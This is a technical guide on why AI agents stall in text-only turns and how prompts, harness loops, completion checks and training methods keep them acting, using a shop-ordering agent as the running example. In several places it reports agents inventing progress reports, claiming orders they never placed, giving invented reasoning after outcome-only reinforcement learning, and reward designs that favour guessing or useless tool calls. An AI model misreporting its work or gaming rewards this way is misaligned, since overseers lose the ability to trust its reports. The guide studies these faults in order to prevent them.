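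Whole runs are slow, so a developer can start by testing a single turn. The harness loads the trajectory up to the turn before the first stall, then samples the next turn many times under each condition. Suppose the shop's agent answers with text alone in 30 of 50 samples. That count falls to 27 when the persona is removed, 29 when the story is reworded, and 26 when plain e-mails replace the wholesaler's friendly ones. It falls to 8 when a summary replaces the history. The summary lowers the rate by 44 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, while the other differences are well within chance. When the harness requires a tool call, the model places the correct order in 45 of 50 samples, so it can do the task, and something in the history is stopping it.

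The persona may still have caused the stall even if deleting it from the system prompt at that turn doesn't help. If the agent has been writing as Mags for 20 turns, her voice is still in the history the model reads. The persona may have filled that history with stories, which now lead the model to write more of them. To test this, the developer has to remove the persona before the first turn and run the whole task again. A chatty partner has to be tested the same way. Sampling one turn only shows what affects the stall at that moment, so finding what led to it takes complete runs.

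Some software restricts how a developer can clear the history. With Claude Fable 5.1, a block of thinking remains valid only if everything before it is unchanged, so deleting chatty turns from the middle of a conversation may cause an error. The service may instead drop later thinking, and the test would then change two things at once. Anthropic describes an alternative that avoids this problem by replacing the entire history with one summary message and a new user message.

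A developer who tries a new model should start it from the first turn, because a model that takes over another model's trajectory may continue that model's habits. If two changes each reduce the stalls a little, the developer should also test them together, since a persona may cause trouble only when the other agent joins the role-play.

### Writing the goal before the character

Suppose that the original prompt read: "You are Mags, the cheerful, proactive manager who has run this shop for thirty years. Look after our drinks." It contains a character and a trait but no measurable goal. A revised version could read:

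> Keep at least 20 cans of every drink in stock. Check the stock each morning. For each drink below 20, order two cases from the cheapest wholesaler that can deliver within a week. An order is complete when the wholesaler's confirmation is in the inbox. The day's work is complete when every drink below 20 has a confirmed order. In messages to customers, write in the cheerful voice of Mags, who has run the shop for thirty years. Use the voice only for wording, and still make every tool call the task needs. Send the owner one message at the end of the day with what you ordered, what it cost and what is still open. Spend up to $100 a day without asking. Ask the owner before spending more, or if no wholesaler can deliver within a week. Place all other orders before you ask.

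The second paragraph is probably the most important. Under the old prompt, an agent could write that the cola was on its way and consider the task of getting drinks done. Under the new prompt, the task is done only when the agent receives a message that only the wholesaler can send. In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI similarly tells developers of coding agents to be explicit about acceptance criteria and about when the agent should continue or ask for help.

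The revised prompt replaces "proactive" with a morning check and a threshold of 20 cans. In Wang and colleagues' detective games, a persona had a consistent effect across stories only when its description named something the agent could do. The verbs in a user's request matter in the same way. Anthropic notes that Claude may only offer suggestions if a user asks whether it can suggest some changes to a function, but will edit the function if told "change this function". Anthropic offers a standing instruction that makes acting the default, and another for developers who want an agent to wait.

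Anthropic and Google Cloud give different advice on personas. Anthropic recommends giving the model a role and says even one sentence helps, but its example is "a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python", which is closer to a job than a character. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 3 sometimes ignores other instructions to stay in an assigned persona, and it tells developers to review the persona and avoid ambiguous situations. Confining Mags to the wording of customer messages is meant to prevent this conflict. Neither company publishes a measurement, and no experiment described so far has tested whether such a sentence works.

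The position of an instruction may matter too. Google Cloud says Gemini 3 may drop limits that appear too early in a complex request, and advises putting the most important ones at the end, where the sample prompt has its spending limit. OpenAI found that for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, instructions in long inputs worked best when placed both before and after the material, and that placing them only before worked better than only after. A developer who changes models should therefore retest the order of the prompt.

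Precise instructions also have drawbacks. An agent told to order "two cases" of cola will run out in a heatwave if it follows the rule literally. Newer models may need fewer such rules. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) says the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for more advanced models. It also warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can make its work worse. A sensible compromise is to be exact about the goal, the test of completion and the limits, and to leave the method open unless the agent gets it wrong.

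### When to speak

Models from the same company can need opposite instructions about progress updates. Claude Opus 5 tends to announce what it is about to do, so Anthropic suggests asking for one sentence before the first tool call and then a short update only when the agent finds something important or changes direction. Claude Fable 5.1 writes few updates, so Anthropic tells developers to delete old prompt lines such as "hold all findings for the final response" and, if that isn't enough, to say when they want an update and what it should contain. Describing the desired updates, with examples, tends to work better than listing what to avoid.

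A prompt line that asks for announcements can cause problems elsewhere, as it did with OpenAI's earlier Codex models. If an agent stops after an announcement, an easy first fix is to remove any line that asks for one.

A harness can also let an agent speak without giving up its turn. Anthropic describes a tool called send_to_user, whose only input is a message. The harness shows the message to the user and returns an acknowledgement, and the agent continues. Claude Fable 5 rarely uses the tool unless the system prompt tells it when to. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* lists a similar tool for Inspect, the institute's testing software, that lets a model notify the user or ask a question. These tools raise the share of turns that contain a tool call, so a developer who adds one should exclude its calls when measuring that share.

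To prevent false progress reports, Anthropic suggests telling Claude Fable 5 to check each claim against a tool result from the same session and to say when something is unverified. The company says this nearly eliminated invented status reports in its tests, even on tasks designed to provoke them. It gives no figures, but the instruction is easy to add, and a developer can check its effect against the log.

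### When to continue without asking

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published prompts that keep agents from handing back unfinished work. They have changed these prompts as the agents' behaviour has changed.

| Model | Behaviour | What the prompt tells the model | When the model may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Hands the turn back too early | Keep going until the request is completely resolved | Only when sure the problem is solved |
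| GPT-5 | Asks the user to confirm assumptions | Choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed and document it | No exception in the sample wording |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Announces a next step, or asks permission for work already requested | Proceed with reversible steps, and carry out any promise before ending the turn | Destructive actions, real changes of scope, or input only the user can give |
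| GPT-6 Astra | Asks where earlier models made assumptions | Treat phrases such as "can you" as requests for action, and prepare a result before asking for approval | Clearly destructive or irreversible steps |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends reminding the model to persist, to use tools instead of guessing, and, optionally, to plan before each tool call. OpenAI says these three reminders together took the model from a "chatbot-like state" to a much more eager agent and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by "close to 20%". This figure comes from the developer's own internal test and could mean either percentage points or a relative gain. OpenAI reports that the model solved 55% of the problems with its best prompt. If that is the final score, the model started at 35% on the first reading and about 46% on the second.

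Even the smaller gain would be large for a few sentences. But OpenAI doesn't report how often the model stopped early with and without the reminders, so some of the improvement could come from better planning or from reading more files. In a separate comparison, it attributes a 4% improvement to explicit planning. The longer prompt behind its best score contains many other instructions, including one to "make sure you ACTUALLY make the tool call" when the model says it will make one.

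The reminder to persist is meant for a model that stops out of habit, but GPT-6 Astra stops because OpenAI designed it to collaborate. It is more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, and it sometimes asks when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption. OpenAI's remedy is to have the model first do all the work it already has permission to do, so that the user has something concrete to approve. For the shop, the model would find the wholesaler, compare prices and draft the e-mail before asking whether $28 is acceptable.

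Anthropic gives two blocks of prompt text for Claude Fable 5.1. The first opens by telling the model that it is working autonomously and that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions during the task. Anthropic says much of the effect comes from this opening. The block also tells the model to check its last paragraph before ending a turn and, if that paragraph contains a plan, a question or a promise, to do the work immediately. The second block tells the model to use the user's request to determine what it must deliver. For developers who have room for only one, the first is the better choice because it keeps most of the effect, though Anthropic publishes no numbers for either block.

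The main risk is that the agent may stop asking questions it should ask. Anthropic warns that the first block can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. In its cheat sheet on coding with GPT-5, OpenAI tells the model not to confirm assumptions because "you can always adjust later", which carries a similar risk outside programming. A developer can usually restore the previous version of the code, but an agent can't adjust an order for 40 cases of cola so easily once the wholesaler has delivered them. An agent that spends money or writes to customers needs a list of the steps where it must stop and ask.

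Forceful wording can also cause problems. People wrote prompts insisting that a model MUST use a tool because some models used tools too rarely. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may use tools too often when given such prompts, and advises plain wording instead. Claude Opus 5 checks its work without being told, so telling it to verify only adds unnecessary checks. GPT-6 Astra may test small code changes more broadly than they require.

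The subject is still relevant to newer models. Anthropic's list of what is different about each model includes finishing long tasks for Claude Fable 5.2 and early stopping in long agent prompts for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Reminders during a run

When a system prompt's influence fades, the obvious remedy is to repeat it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested when to send a reminder and what it should contain. The reminders were meant to preserve a persona, so the results apply only indirectly to an agent that has to finish a task.

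In one experiment, models were told to play a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who describes the school day to a friend, played by another model. There were 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. If the model kept to its persona, the score should have stayed about the same.

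The researchers compared three kinds of reminder:

- two fixed sentences telling the model to remember its persona and reflect it naturally;
- the complete persona description again;
- a new instruction of two to four sentences, written by a monitoring model that saw which symptoms had become too weak or too strong.

They sent the first two reminders either on a fixed schedule of three times per conversation or whenever the score had moved far enough from its starting value. They sent the third only when the score had moved that far. Each reminder affected a single reply and then disappeared from the history.

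| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two fixed sentences, on schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two fixed sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, on schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All the reminders slowed the drift, but none stopped it. The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, because no reminder could take effect before then. The scores had already fallen by several points by then. Over the whole conversation, the group with specific instructions lost 7.7 points, about 61% less than the 19.9 points lost by the group without reminders.

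Waiting for drift before sending a reminder brought no overall advantage over sending reminders on a schedule. It didn't reduce their number either. Groups with fixed wording typically received four or five reminders when they were sent after drift, compared with three on the schedule. Leins and colleagues point out that a system that waits for drift can respond only after the damage has begun. The effect of a reminder also seems to wear off quickly. On the original schedule, scores barely changed across intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points across intervals without one, although the intervals without one include the steep decline at the start.

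Specific instructions have a large advantage, but the experiment can't show why. The monitoring model had the recent conversation, the ratings and the full persona, and nobody tested these separately. It also worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so it may have taught the student only to score well on them. The same four models played the students and judged them.

Reminding a stalled agent of its persona could make matters worse, since a fresh description of Mags may prompt another story about the shop. The comparison with a target might still carry over. The harness has data showing that the cola is at six cans and that no order has been logged, so it can include both facts in a message. In Vending-Bench, o3-mini received the same general reminder after every announcement and kept making announcements. Nobody has tested whether a message based on the log would have worked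 better, but it would at least have contradicted the model's claim that it was continuing.

The harness should add reminders without changing the rest of the conversation history. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts system messages that apply to one turn. The harness adds a new copy of the reminder each time and leaves the old ones in place, and the model reads only the latest. Inserting ordinary messages and later deleting them would count as editing the history.

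### After a text-only turn

A prompt can only make a text-only turn less likely. The harness determines what happens next, and it has four basic options.

| Response | Suitable when | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | A person reads each reply and can answer | Unfinished work looks like a normal ending. |
| Ask the user | The agent lacks information or permission | The run waits, perhaps all night. |
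| Send a "continue" message | The agent has announced a step or returned nothing | The agent may work past completion or guess the answer to a question it should have asked. |
| Force a tool call | Reminders have failed | The call may be pointless or wrong. |

They work best in combination. In the following pseudocode for the shop, the harness tries the gentler responses first:

```
reply = model(history)

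if reply contains tool calls:
    run them and add the results to history
    if a change that the task requires succeeded:
        reminders = 0
        forced = false

else if the environment meets the task's conditions:
    end the run as "complete"

else if reply asks for something only the owner can provide:
    ask the owner and add the answer to history

else if reminders < 2:
    add "The log has no cola order. Place it or report the obstacle."
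    reminders = reminders + 1

else if not forced:
    require a tool call in the next turn
    forced = true

else:
    end the run as "stalled"
```

The counter returns to zero only after a change that the task requires. If any tool call reset it, an agent could alternate forever between checking the stock and telling stories. The counter also prevents the harness from sending o3-mini's reminder a hundred times. The program records "complete" and "stalled" separately, so the developer doesn't have to work out later which runs ended with an unkept promise.

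The third condition is the hardest to program, because a question in ordinary text can look like an announcement. A safer approach is to give the agent one tool for asking the owner and another for reporting an obstacle, so that the harness can treat any remaining text as a stall. These tools also make it less dangerous to require a tool call. An agent that must call a tool but has only an order tool may place an order just to satisfy the rule. Kozachek and Srivastava's idle agents, which had to act every turn, often just reread files.

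Continue messages can help a great deal even when the model doesn't improve. In the earlier calculation, with a 2% risk of a text-only turn at each step, rescuing the agent 90% of the time raised the share of runs that reach step 50 from about 36% to about 90%. Few continue messages are needed, since a 50-step run contains one text-only turn on average. With a rescue rate of 50%, the risk of the run ending is 1% per step, and only about 61% of runs reach step 50, so the developer should measure the rescue rate instead of assuming it.

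The same messages can do damage at the end of a run if the harness can't tell that the work is complete. Suppose 90 of 100 agents finish their orders and each receives one more request to continue. If 5% of them order again, the shop gets four or five duplicate deliveries. The pseudocode therefore checks the environment before sending a reminder.

UK AISI's Inspect lets developers program these choices through a setting called on_continue. A developer can supply either a fixed message, which Inspect sends only after a turn without a tool call, or a function that examines the run. The function can end the run, let it continue silently, change the agent's state or return a message. Inspect sends a returned message even if the agent has just made a tool call, so the function has to check for tool calls itself. One that always returns "please continue" would interrupt every working turn.

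Inspect handles some refusals separately. If a content filter blocks a reply, Inspect can retry the same request a set number of times. A reminder to use tools would be the wrong response to a refusal. Inspect can also shorten a long history by removing old messages, but this may keep the conversation permanently below the message limit, so the run never ends. UK AISI suggests adding a time or token limit.

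### Checking that the work is complete

Rasa, a company that makes software for customer service agents, has a finish tool similar to Inspect's submit tool, called task_completed, which takes no input. If the model calls it along with other tools, the harness processes the other results before ending the run. If the model calls it without a closing message to the user, the run stays open. This last rule guards against an agent that finishes without telling the customer, which is the opposite of announcing completion without calling the tool.

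Nate (2026), in *Improve isComplete logic to check for pending tool calls*, describes a weaker check added to Continue, an open coding agent. With this change, the program marks an agent as complete only if no tool calls are pending. The check misses an agent that writes "I'm updating the file now" without making the call, because nothing is pending and the program treats the sentence as a final response.

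The stronger check compares the environment with the goal. Inspect can do this when a task has a scorer, a program that judges the result. The default is one attempt, but if a developer allows three, Inspect scores each submission and sends the agent back to work if the submission is wrong and attempts remain. For the shop, the scorer would ignore the agent's report and look for a confirmed order for every drink below 20 cans. In the invented run where the agent reported an order it had never placed, this check would have rejected the report and, if more than one attempt was allowed, let the agent try again.

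An agent that gets several attempts and learns whether each answer is right can guess, so its result isn't comparable with that of an agent with one attempt. The check also covers only what the developer thought to include. If it looks for any e-mail that mentions cola, a thank-you note that mentions it could pass.

Many tasks, such as writing a good product description, have no simple test, but a second model can review the result. Anthropic says that separate reviewers that start without the agent's history tend to do better than the agent's own criticism. One benefit is that such a reviewer hasn't read the agent's many confident announcements. It should still receive the work itself and the tool records, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Anthropic recommends removing separate verification steps for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its own work, so the developer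 should measure whether a reviewer finds enough errors to justify the expense.

### Fewer messages between agents

When two agents talk to each other, the simplest way for the harness to limit the conversation is to cap the number of messages, as in CAMEL. A cap that is too low will cut off real negotiations, so the developer should base it on how long successful ones take. If nearly all the shop's deals close within 10 messages, a limit of 15 leaves some room. At the limit, the harness should pass the matter to the owner or ask each agent for a decision, because just ending the conversation could leave an agreed order unplaced.

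A second rule can stop empty exchanges earlier. If several consecutive messages bring no new price, quantity, date, request or decision, the harness closes the channel until something changes. A program can detect some of these items by searching for numbers and product names, and a small model could judge the rest. The rule would have ended the nightly celebrations in Anthropic's shop after a few messages. But it could also stop an agent from repeating a question that the other has ignored, so an unanswered question should keep the channel open.

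MetaGPT, a 2023 system for writing software with several agents, largely replaces conversation with documents. Its agents have the jobs of a software company. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, and an engineer writes code from the design. The agents publish their work in a shared pool, and each takes what it needs for its job. The engineer, for example, receives a design to implement rather than a chat message that might lead it to exchange compliments.

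The same idea would suit the shop and its chief executive. Instead of chatting, the manager would fill in a purchase request with the product, quantity, price, delivery date and reason. The chief executive could approve it, refuse it or request one missing fact. The form would have no field for thanks, and each request would lead to an order or a decision not to order. The program should use the result of the tool call to record whether the order has been sent. Otherwise the agent could write "ordered" without having sent an order, just as it could in a chat.

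Documents are also useful when one agent takes over from another or continues its own work after the harness has cleared the history. Anthropic used structured files to pass context between sessions on long coding projects. It later divided the work among a planner, a generator that builds the software and an evaluator. For summaries of long conversations, the company recommends keeping decisions, limits, exact numbers, the current state and any unfulfilled promises, and condensing the model's own explanations much further. Condensing the explanations removes most of the talk the model might otherwise continue.

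A fixed form can lose information it has no field for, such as a wholesaler's remark that it will close for two weeks. Adding a notes field solves this but gives the agents a place to chat, so the field needs a length limit. A false entry, such as the AI Village's imaginary contact list, can seem more reliable in a form than in a conversation. MetaGPT sets the agents' jobs and the order of work as well as the format of their documents, so comparing it with a chat-based system would not show how much the documents contribute.

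### Testing the repair

If a test set contains only tasks where the agent used to stall, almost any change that pushes it to act will look good. The shop's developer could instead use 50 tasks, including 30 ordinary shortages. In another ten, every drink is already above 20 cans, so the agent should report this and stop. In the last ten, the agent needs an answer from the owner, for instance because every available order exceeds the spending limit.

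If the agent orders cola in the second group, it is still working after finishing the task, and if it exceeds the limit in the third, it has stopped asking necessary questions. The developer should also count calls that repeat an earlier one with no reason to expect a new result. Ten tasks are enough to expose a serious problem but can't rule out a smaller one. Even if the agent asks in all ten, the true rate of missed questions could be as high as 26%, because an agent with that rate would still ask in all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The third group should be much larger if the agent can spend the owner's money.

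## Training methods that keep agents acting

Prompts and harness rules work around a model's habits, but a developer who can change the model's weights can try to remove those habits by training the model on records of successful runs or by letting it act and rewarding the results. Most studies of these methods measured task success and didn't count text-only turns, so the evidence that training makes agents better at tasks is stronger than the evidence that it makes them talk less.

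### Imitating successful runs

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, built an early training set of agent runs in four steps:

1. They collected or generated 35,341 instructions for six kinds of task, including household chores in a text game, online shopping and database queries.
2. GPT-4 attempted the tasks, writing a short thought before each action.
3. They kept only the runs that earned full marks, with a lower threshold for website navigation because it was so hard. This left 1,866 trajectories.
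4. They trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to reproduce the agent's turns in these trajectories.

Before training, the largest Llama model responded to an error from one of its function calls by telling the user to implement the function. After training, it corrected the call. It also completed 86% of the household tasks, up from 6%, although the training set contained other tasks from the same game.

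The researchers didn't train on agent runs alone. They minimised a weighted sum,

loss = η × L(agent runs) + (1 − η) × L(conversations)

where each L measures how improbable the model finds the recorded replies, and η is the weight on agent runs. The best value they found was 0.2, so four fifths of the weight went to ordinary conversations that users had held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This seems an odd choice if conversation is what makes agents stall, but the results support it. In the table, a score of 1 is the average of the models compared. Familiar tasks are of the same kinds as those in the training set.

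| Training data | 7B model, familiar tasks | 7B model, new tasks | 70B model, familiar tasks | 70B model, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Llama 2 chat | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Agent runs only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 2.47 | 0.87 |
| Both | 1.96 | 0.67 | 2.55 | 1.40 |

Training on agent runs alone made the small model much better at familiar tasks but worse than before at new ones. Training on conversations alone produced nearly all of its improvement on new tasks. On new tasks, only the large model clearly benefited from agent runs. *Enhancing the General Agent Capabilities of Low-Parameter LLMs* (2024) also kept the share of agent data small, because a model that lost general ability became a worse agent.

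As with Vicuna, the quality of the conversations may have mattered more than their format, since the conversations came from stronger models than Llama 2. The reported advantage of the mix is slightly overstated, because Zeng and colleagues chose η using results on the same new tasks they report.

*Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns from such records. An agent's turn usually follows a rigid layout, with labels for the thought and the action and a structured list of inputs. During training, the model's error on the layout soon fell to 0.04, while its error on the content was still 0.54. The model had learned the format of an action well before it learned which action to take.

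They therefore rewrote the agent runs as ordinary dialogue. Separate user messages ask for the next step, the tool to use, and the tool's inputs, so each of the model's replies contains one decision. A small set of separate examples teaches the strict layouts a harness needs. The score on a test of tool use rose from 61.8 to 64.9, but the rewritten data contained almost twice as many tokens. More convincingly, a version that gave less weight to skills the model learned quickly, such as formatting, scored 66.3 with slightly fewer tokens than the original.

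Agent training can also teach a model to use tools when it shouldn't. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on agent runs answered ordinary questions in the format of a tool call or called functions that didn't exist. They attribute this to the training data, in which prompts that offered tools mostly came with requests that needed them, and ordinary conversation mostly came with prompts that offered none. A model trained this way could learn to call a tool whenever one was offered. Chen and colleagues added examples of the missing combinations, such as a prompt that offers tools followed by a question that needs none. On their test of these errors, where higher is better, the new model scored 89.1. A model trained by the *AgentTuning* method scored 84.5, and one trained on a different set of agent runs scored 40.4, below the original Llama 2's 78.7.

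### Dialogues built on real commands

Both training sets are mostly short jobs with a single instruction. In *ISE* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the training runs are long conversations in which a simulated user keeps adding requests while the agent works on a real computer system.

The researchers generated about 44,000 jobs, each combining a type of user, two or three areas of work, several concrete tasks and a level of difficulty. A language model then played the user, and the agent carried out every command in an isolated workspace. In one run, the user was a product manager who wanted an analysis of her team's work. The agent tried to fetch the project's files, but the server rejected its credentials. The user decided to continue without the server, so the agent wrote the analysis script locally, ran it and scheduled it to run again.

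The agent in this run couldn't continue as if the files had arrived, because the next command would have failed. Training on invented tool results would be a worse way to teach agents to handle such failures, because a model that invents results tends to invent successful ones.

The simulated user is a weak point because a chat model playing a user may start to talk like an assistant, as the echoing customers did. An agent trained on such conversations would learn to continue exchanges in which two assistants offer each other help. Luo and colleagues told the simulator to stay in the user's role, write in a style that suited the user's experience, and make one request at a time based on what had happened so far. They then searched the user's turns for 23 phrases typical of assistants, such as "I'd be happy to", and found them in 40 of 202,997 turns.

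That is a very low rate, but a list of phrases can't catch every change of role. It might have missed the hotel guest who wrote "I've saved that offer for you." The researchers also didn't run the simulator without its rules, so the effect of the rules is unknown.

A run entered the training set only if the simulated user declared the job complete, which happened for fewer than half of the generated jobs. The simulated user decided by reading the conversation, including the agent's account of its work. If the agent claimed a success that the commands didn't produce, the simulated user might still declare the job complete, and the narrated action would become a training example. The automatic checks afterwards looked for assistant phrases, repeated calls and malformed inputs, but didn't compare the agent's claims with its log.

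On a separate test of 114 tasks, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 22 before the training and 43 (37.7%) afterwards. When the researchers cut off every training run after the user's first request, the trained model completed 32. The 11-task difference suggests that the later turns matter, but its standard error is about 7 tasks, so it could be due to chance. According to the researchers' reading of the failures, the model trained on single requests finished the first job, then failed when the user referred to "that script you just wrote".

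The same training lowered the models' scores by a few points on tests that need only a single function call. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, improved from 30.7% to 38.6% on the 114 tasks, but its safety score appears to have fallen from 0.94 to 0.71. The small model's safety score rose slightly, so the training data alone can't explain the fall.

### Rewarding results

Imitation learning trains a model on examples of good runs. Reinforcement learning on outcomes has the model produce its own runs and makes the more successful ones more likely. Because the reward comes from the environment, an agent can't earn it by describing work it hasn't done.

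Schmied and colleagues tried this after measuring how rarely their model pressed the button it had calculated was best. On each training turn, the model wrote its reasoning and then a line naming an action. A program extracted the action, pressed that button and returned the payout as the reward. If the program found no valid action, it added a penalty of −5. The researchers trained the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models this way for 30,000 updates.

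Both models then earned closer to what they would have made by always pressing the best button. The smaller one tried 12% more of the available buttons. When its record contained up to ten repetitions, it copied the most frequent button in 35% of choices, down from 70%, but copying stayed high when the record was very repetitive. An agent that has announced the same step forty times might therefore be hard to fix this way.

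It is less clear how much the training narrowed the gap between saying and doing. Schmied and colleagues measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, before this kind of training, and didn't report it for any model afterward. They infer from better play that the gap narrowed. That is reasonable, but a model could also play better because it calculates better, while still failing to act on its calculations just as often.

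They also found that a small change in the reward had a large effect on behaviour. Adding a bonus of 1 for trying a new button raised the share of buttons the model tried from 50% to 70%. Models trained to imitate 32,000 games by an expert program played about as well as the expert, while models trained on rewards did not, so imitation may be the better place to start if good examples exist.

### Success with invented reasons

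Some actions bring a reward immediately, such as pressing a button, but others take longer, such as ordering cola that reaches the shop days later. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore rewarded whole runs in *RAGEN* rather than individual actions. They trained small Qwen models on four tasks: choosing between two gambles, solving a box-pushing puzzle, crossing a slippery frozen lake, and shopping online.

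In one version of the method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares the results. Each run gets the score

advantage = (R − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

where R is the run's total reward. Training makes every token in an above-average run more likely and every token in a below-average run less likely. This includes the words of the reasoning, whether or not they contributed to the result.

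The models often improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training, they gave varied reasons for their choices, but later they repeated the same phrases and made the same moves. The researchers call this the "Echo Trap". It resembles the loops agents fall into within a single run, but this repetition develops in the weights over many rounds of training. A fall in the variety of rewards was an early sign of collapse. On the frozen lake, the variety dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Training only on the tasks with the most varied results delayed or prevented the collapse.

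When only success was rewarded, the reasoning also deteriorated in agents that were doing well. Some runs earned high rewards despite incoherent reasoning or descriptions that didn't match the state of the puzzle. In the box puzzle, the average reasoning length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. Models trained without written reasoning did about as well on that puzzle (20.7% compared with 21.5%), so the reasoning had little effect on the result, and rewarding success alone didn't train the model to keep it accurate.

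This is a different fault from a false report of success. An agent trained this way could order the cola correctly and explain the order with an invented e-mail. That would mislead a developer who later read the reasoning to find out why a run failed. Wang and colleagues subtracted a small penalty of 0.1 when the reasoning and the action were not in the required format, but this only ensures that some reasoning is present. They think that when a long task has a single reward at the end, sound reasoning and lucky guesses are rewarded alike, and they propose rewards for partly correct steps as future work. Their models had 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's agents.

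### Why not simply penalise text?

A developer whose agent talks too much might penalize each text-only turn, as Schmied and colleagues did for turns without a valid action. Their penalty was harmless because every turn of the game required a button press. In the shop, some turns should contain only text and some tool calls are useless, so a similar penalty could do harm.

Suppose the reward for a run is

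R = S − 0.1 × T

where S is 1 if the right drinks are on order at the end and 0 otherwise, and T is the number of text-only turns.

| Run | S | T | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the owner a necessary question, then places the right orders | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Guesses the owner's answer, happens to be right and places the same orders | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Tells stories for ten turns and orders nothing | 0 | 10 | −1.0 |
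| Checks the stock ten times and orders nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The guess gets a higher reward than the question. The last two runs are equally useless to the owner, but the one with the stock checks gets a higher reward. If these two runs form a group in the method above, their mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the stock checks get an advantage of +1 and the stories get −1. Training would then make pointless stock checks more likely. The effect is greatest on hard tasks, where most runs fail and nearly all the differences in their rewards come from the penalty.

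Penalizing every turn, with or without a tool call, removes this preference but can encourage the agent to give up early. If success earns a reward of 1, a full attempt takes 20 turns, and the penalty is 0.02 per turn, an attempt with probability q of success earns q − 0.4 on average. Giving up after one turn earns −0.02, so the agent does better by giving up whenever its chance of success is below 38%. Reducing the penalty to 0.002 per turn lowers that threshold to about 4%, so the penalty should be very small compared with the reward for finishing.

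An agent rewarded for each order could also split one order for two cases into many small ones. The safest reward depends on the final state of the shop, with separate checks for the few things that state can't show, such as whether the agent asked before exceeding the limit.

### Training when to speak

A voice assistant can't stay silent while it works, because the caller may think the line is dead. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), Alibaba's report on a model that talks and uses tools at the same time, describes training the model to decide when to speak. Labels mark the turns where an acknowledgement is required, optional or disallowed, and training penalises premature promises and filler. If the shop took orders by telephone, "Let me check the stock" might be required before a slow look-up, and "Your cola is on its way" would be a premature promise until the wholesaler had confirmed.

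The labels keep the agent from being penalized for a sentence the caller needs, which can happen with the simple penalty. But they make training more laborious, because a person or program has to decide what the caller needs at each turn.

The model practises in simulated businesses that have their own tools, database and written policy. A second model plays the caller. It can't see the agent's tool calls, so it has to rely on what the agent tells it, as a real caller would. After each conversation, a program makes three checks:

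- whether the final database matches the result that the task requires;
- whether the agent changed anything it wasn't allowed to change;
- whether it followed the rules of the conversation, such as confirming details before an order and reporting its progress truthfully.

The agent has to pass the database check and follow the rules, and a fluent reply can't make up for failing the check. A reward for success alone doesn't account for broken rules. Additional rewards for intermediate steps and single turns make it easier to identify where a conversation went wrong.

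Before training, a program also replays a known solution to each task to confirm that the tools can produce the required result. If the model fails a task repeatedly, the pipeline checks the environment before it counts the failure as a weakness of the model.

On a test of spoken customer service, the model's task success rate was 82.0%, up from 78.4% for the previous version. On another test, it responded to background speech in 13% of cases, down from 73%. The two versions differ in many ways, so neither improvement can be credited to the labels or the penalties.

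When an agent works mainly by talking, as in a negotiation, it needs to learn which words are useful. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, trained a small model to reach its goals in conversations without wasting words. For each message the model writes, a larger model suggests two alternatives. One says the same thing in fewer words, and the other may change the approach, for instance by accepting a limit the partner has stated. The program gets one reply from the partner to each version, estimates how much the exchange has advanced the agent's goal, and chooses the alternative with the most progress per token.

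Suppose the original message has 40 tokens and a progress score of 0.2, or 0.005 per token. A shorter version has 20 tokens and scores 0.15, or 0.0075 per token. A message with a different offer has 50 tokens and scores 0.5, or 0.01 per token. The program chooses the 50-token message because it has the highest score per token. The larger model then uses that message as a guide when it grades the small model's original words, and the small model learns from these grades.

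| Method | Goal score (0 to 10) | Tokens the agent wrote | Turns by both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.33 | 300 | 13.1 |
| Prompt that asks for concise messages | 4.69 | 235 | 13.0 |
| Training with the chosen alternatives | 5.61 | 281 | 14.2 |

The training improved the results but made the conversations about one turn longer. A developer who only wants fewer words would do better with the prompt. Gong and colleagues admit that their measure of progress can favour a short promise that leaves the agreement unclear, because it covers only the next reply. A language model judged whether the agents had reached their goals, and the agents had no work to do outside the conversation, so an agent could learn to negotiate more efficiently and still fail to send the order.

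### Training the persona itself

Developers can also train a character into the model instead of describing it in a prompt. *Open Character Training*, a 2025 paper by Maiya and colleagues, describes a method that starts with a written list of the character's traits. A stronger model answers questions in that character, and the model being trained learns to prefer these answers to its own. It then writes reflections about itself and conversations with itself, and trains on those too.

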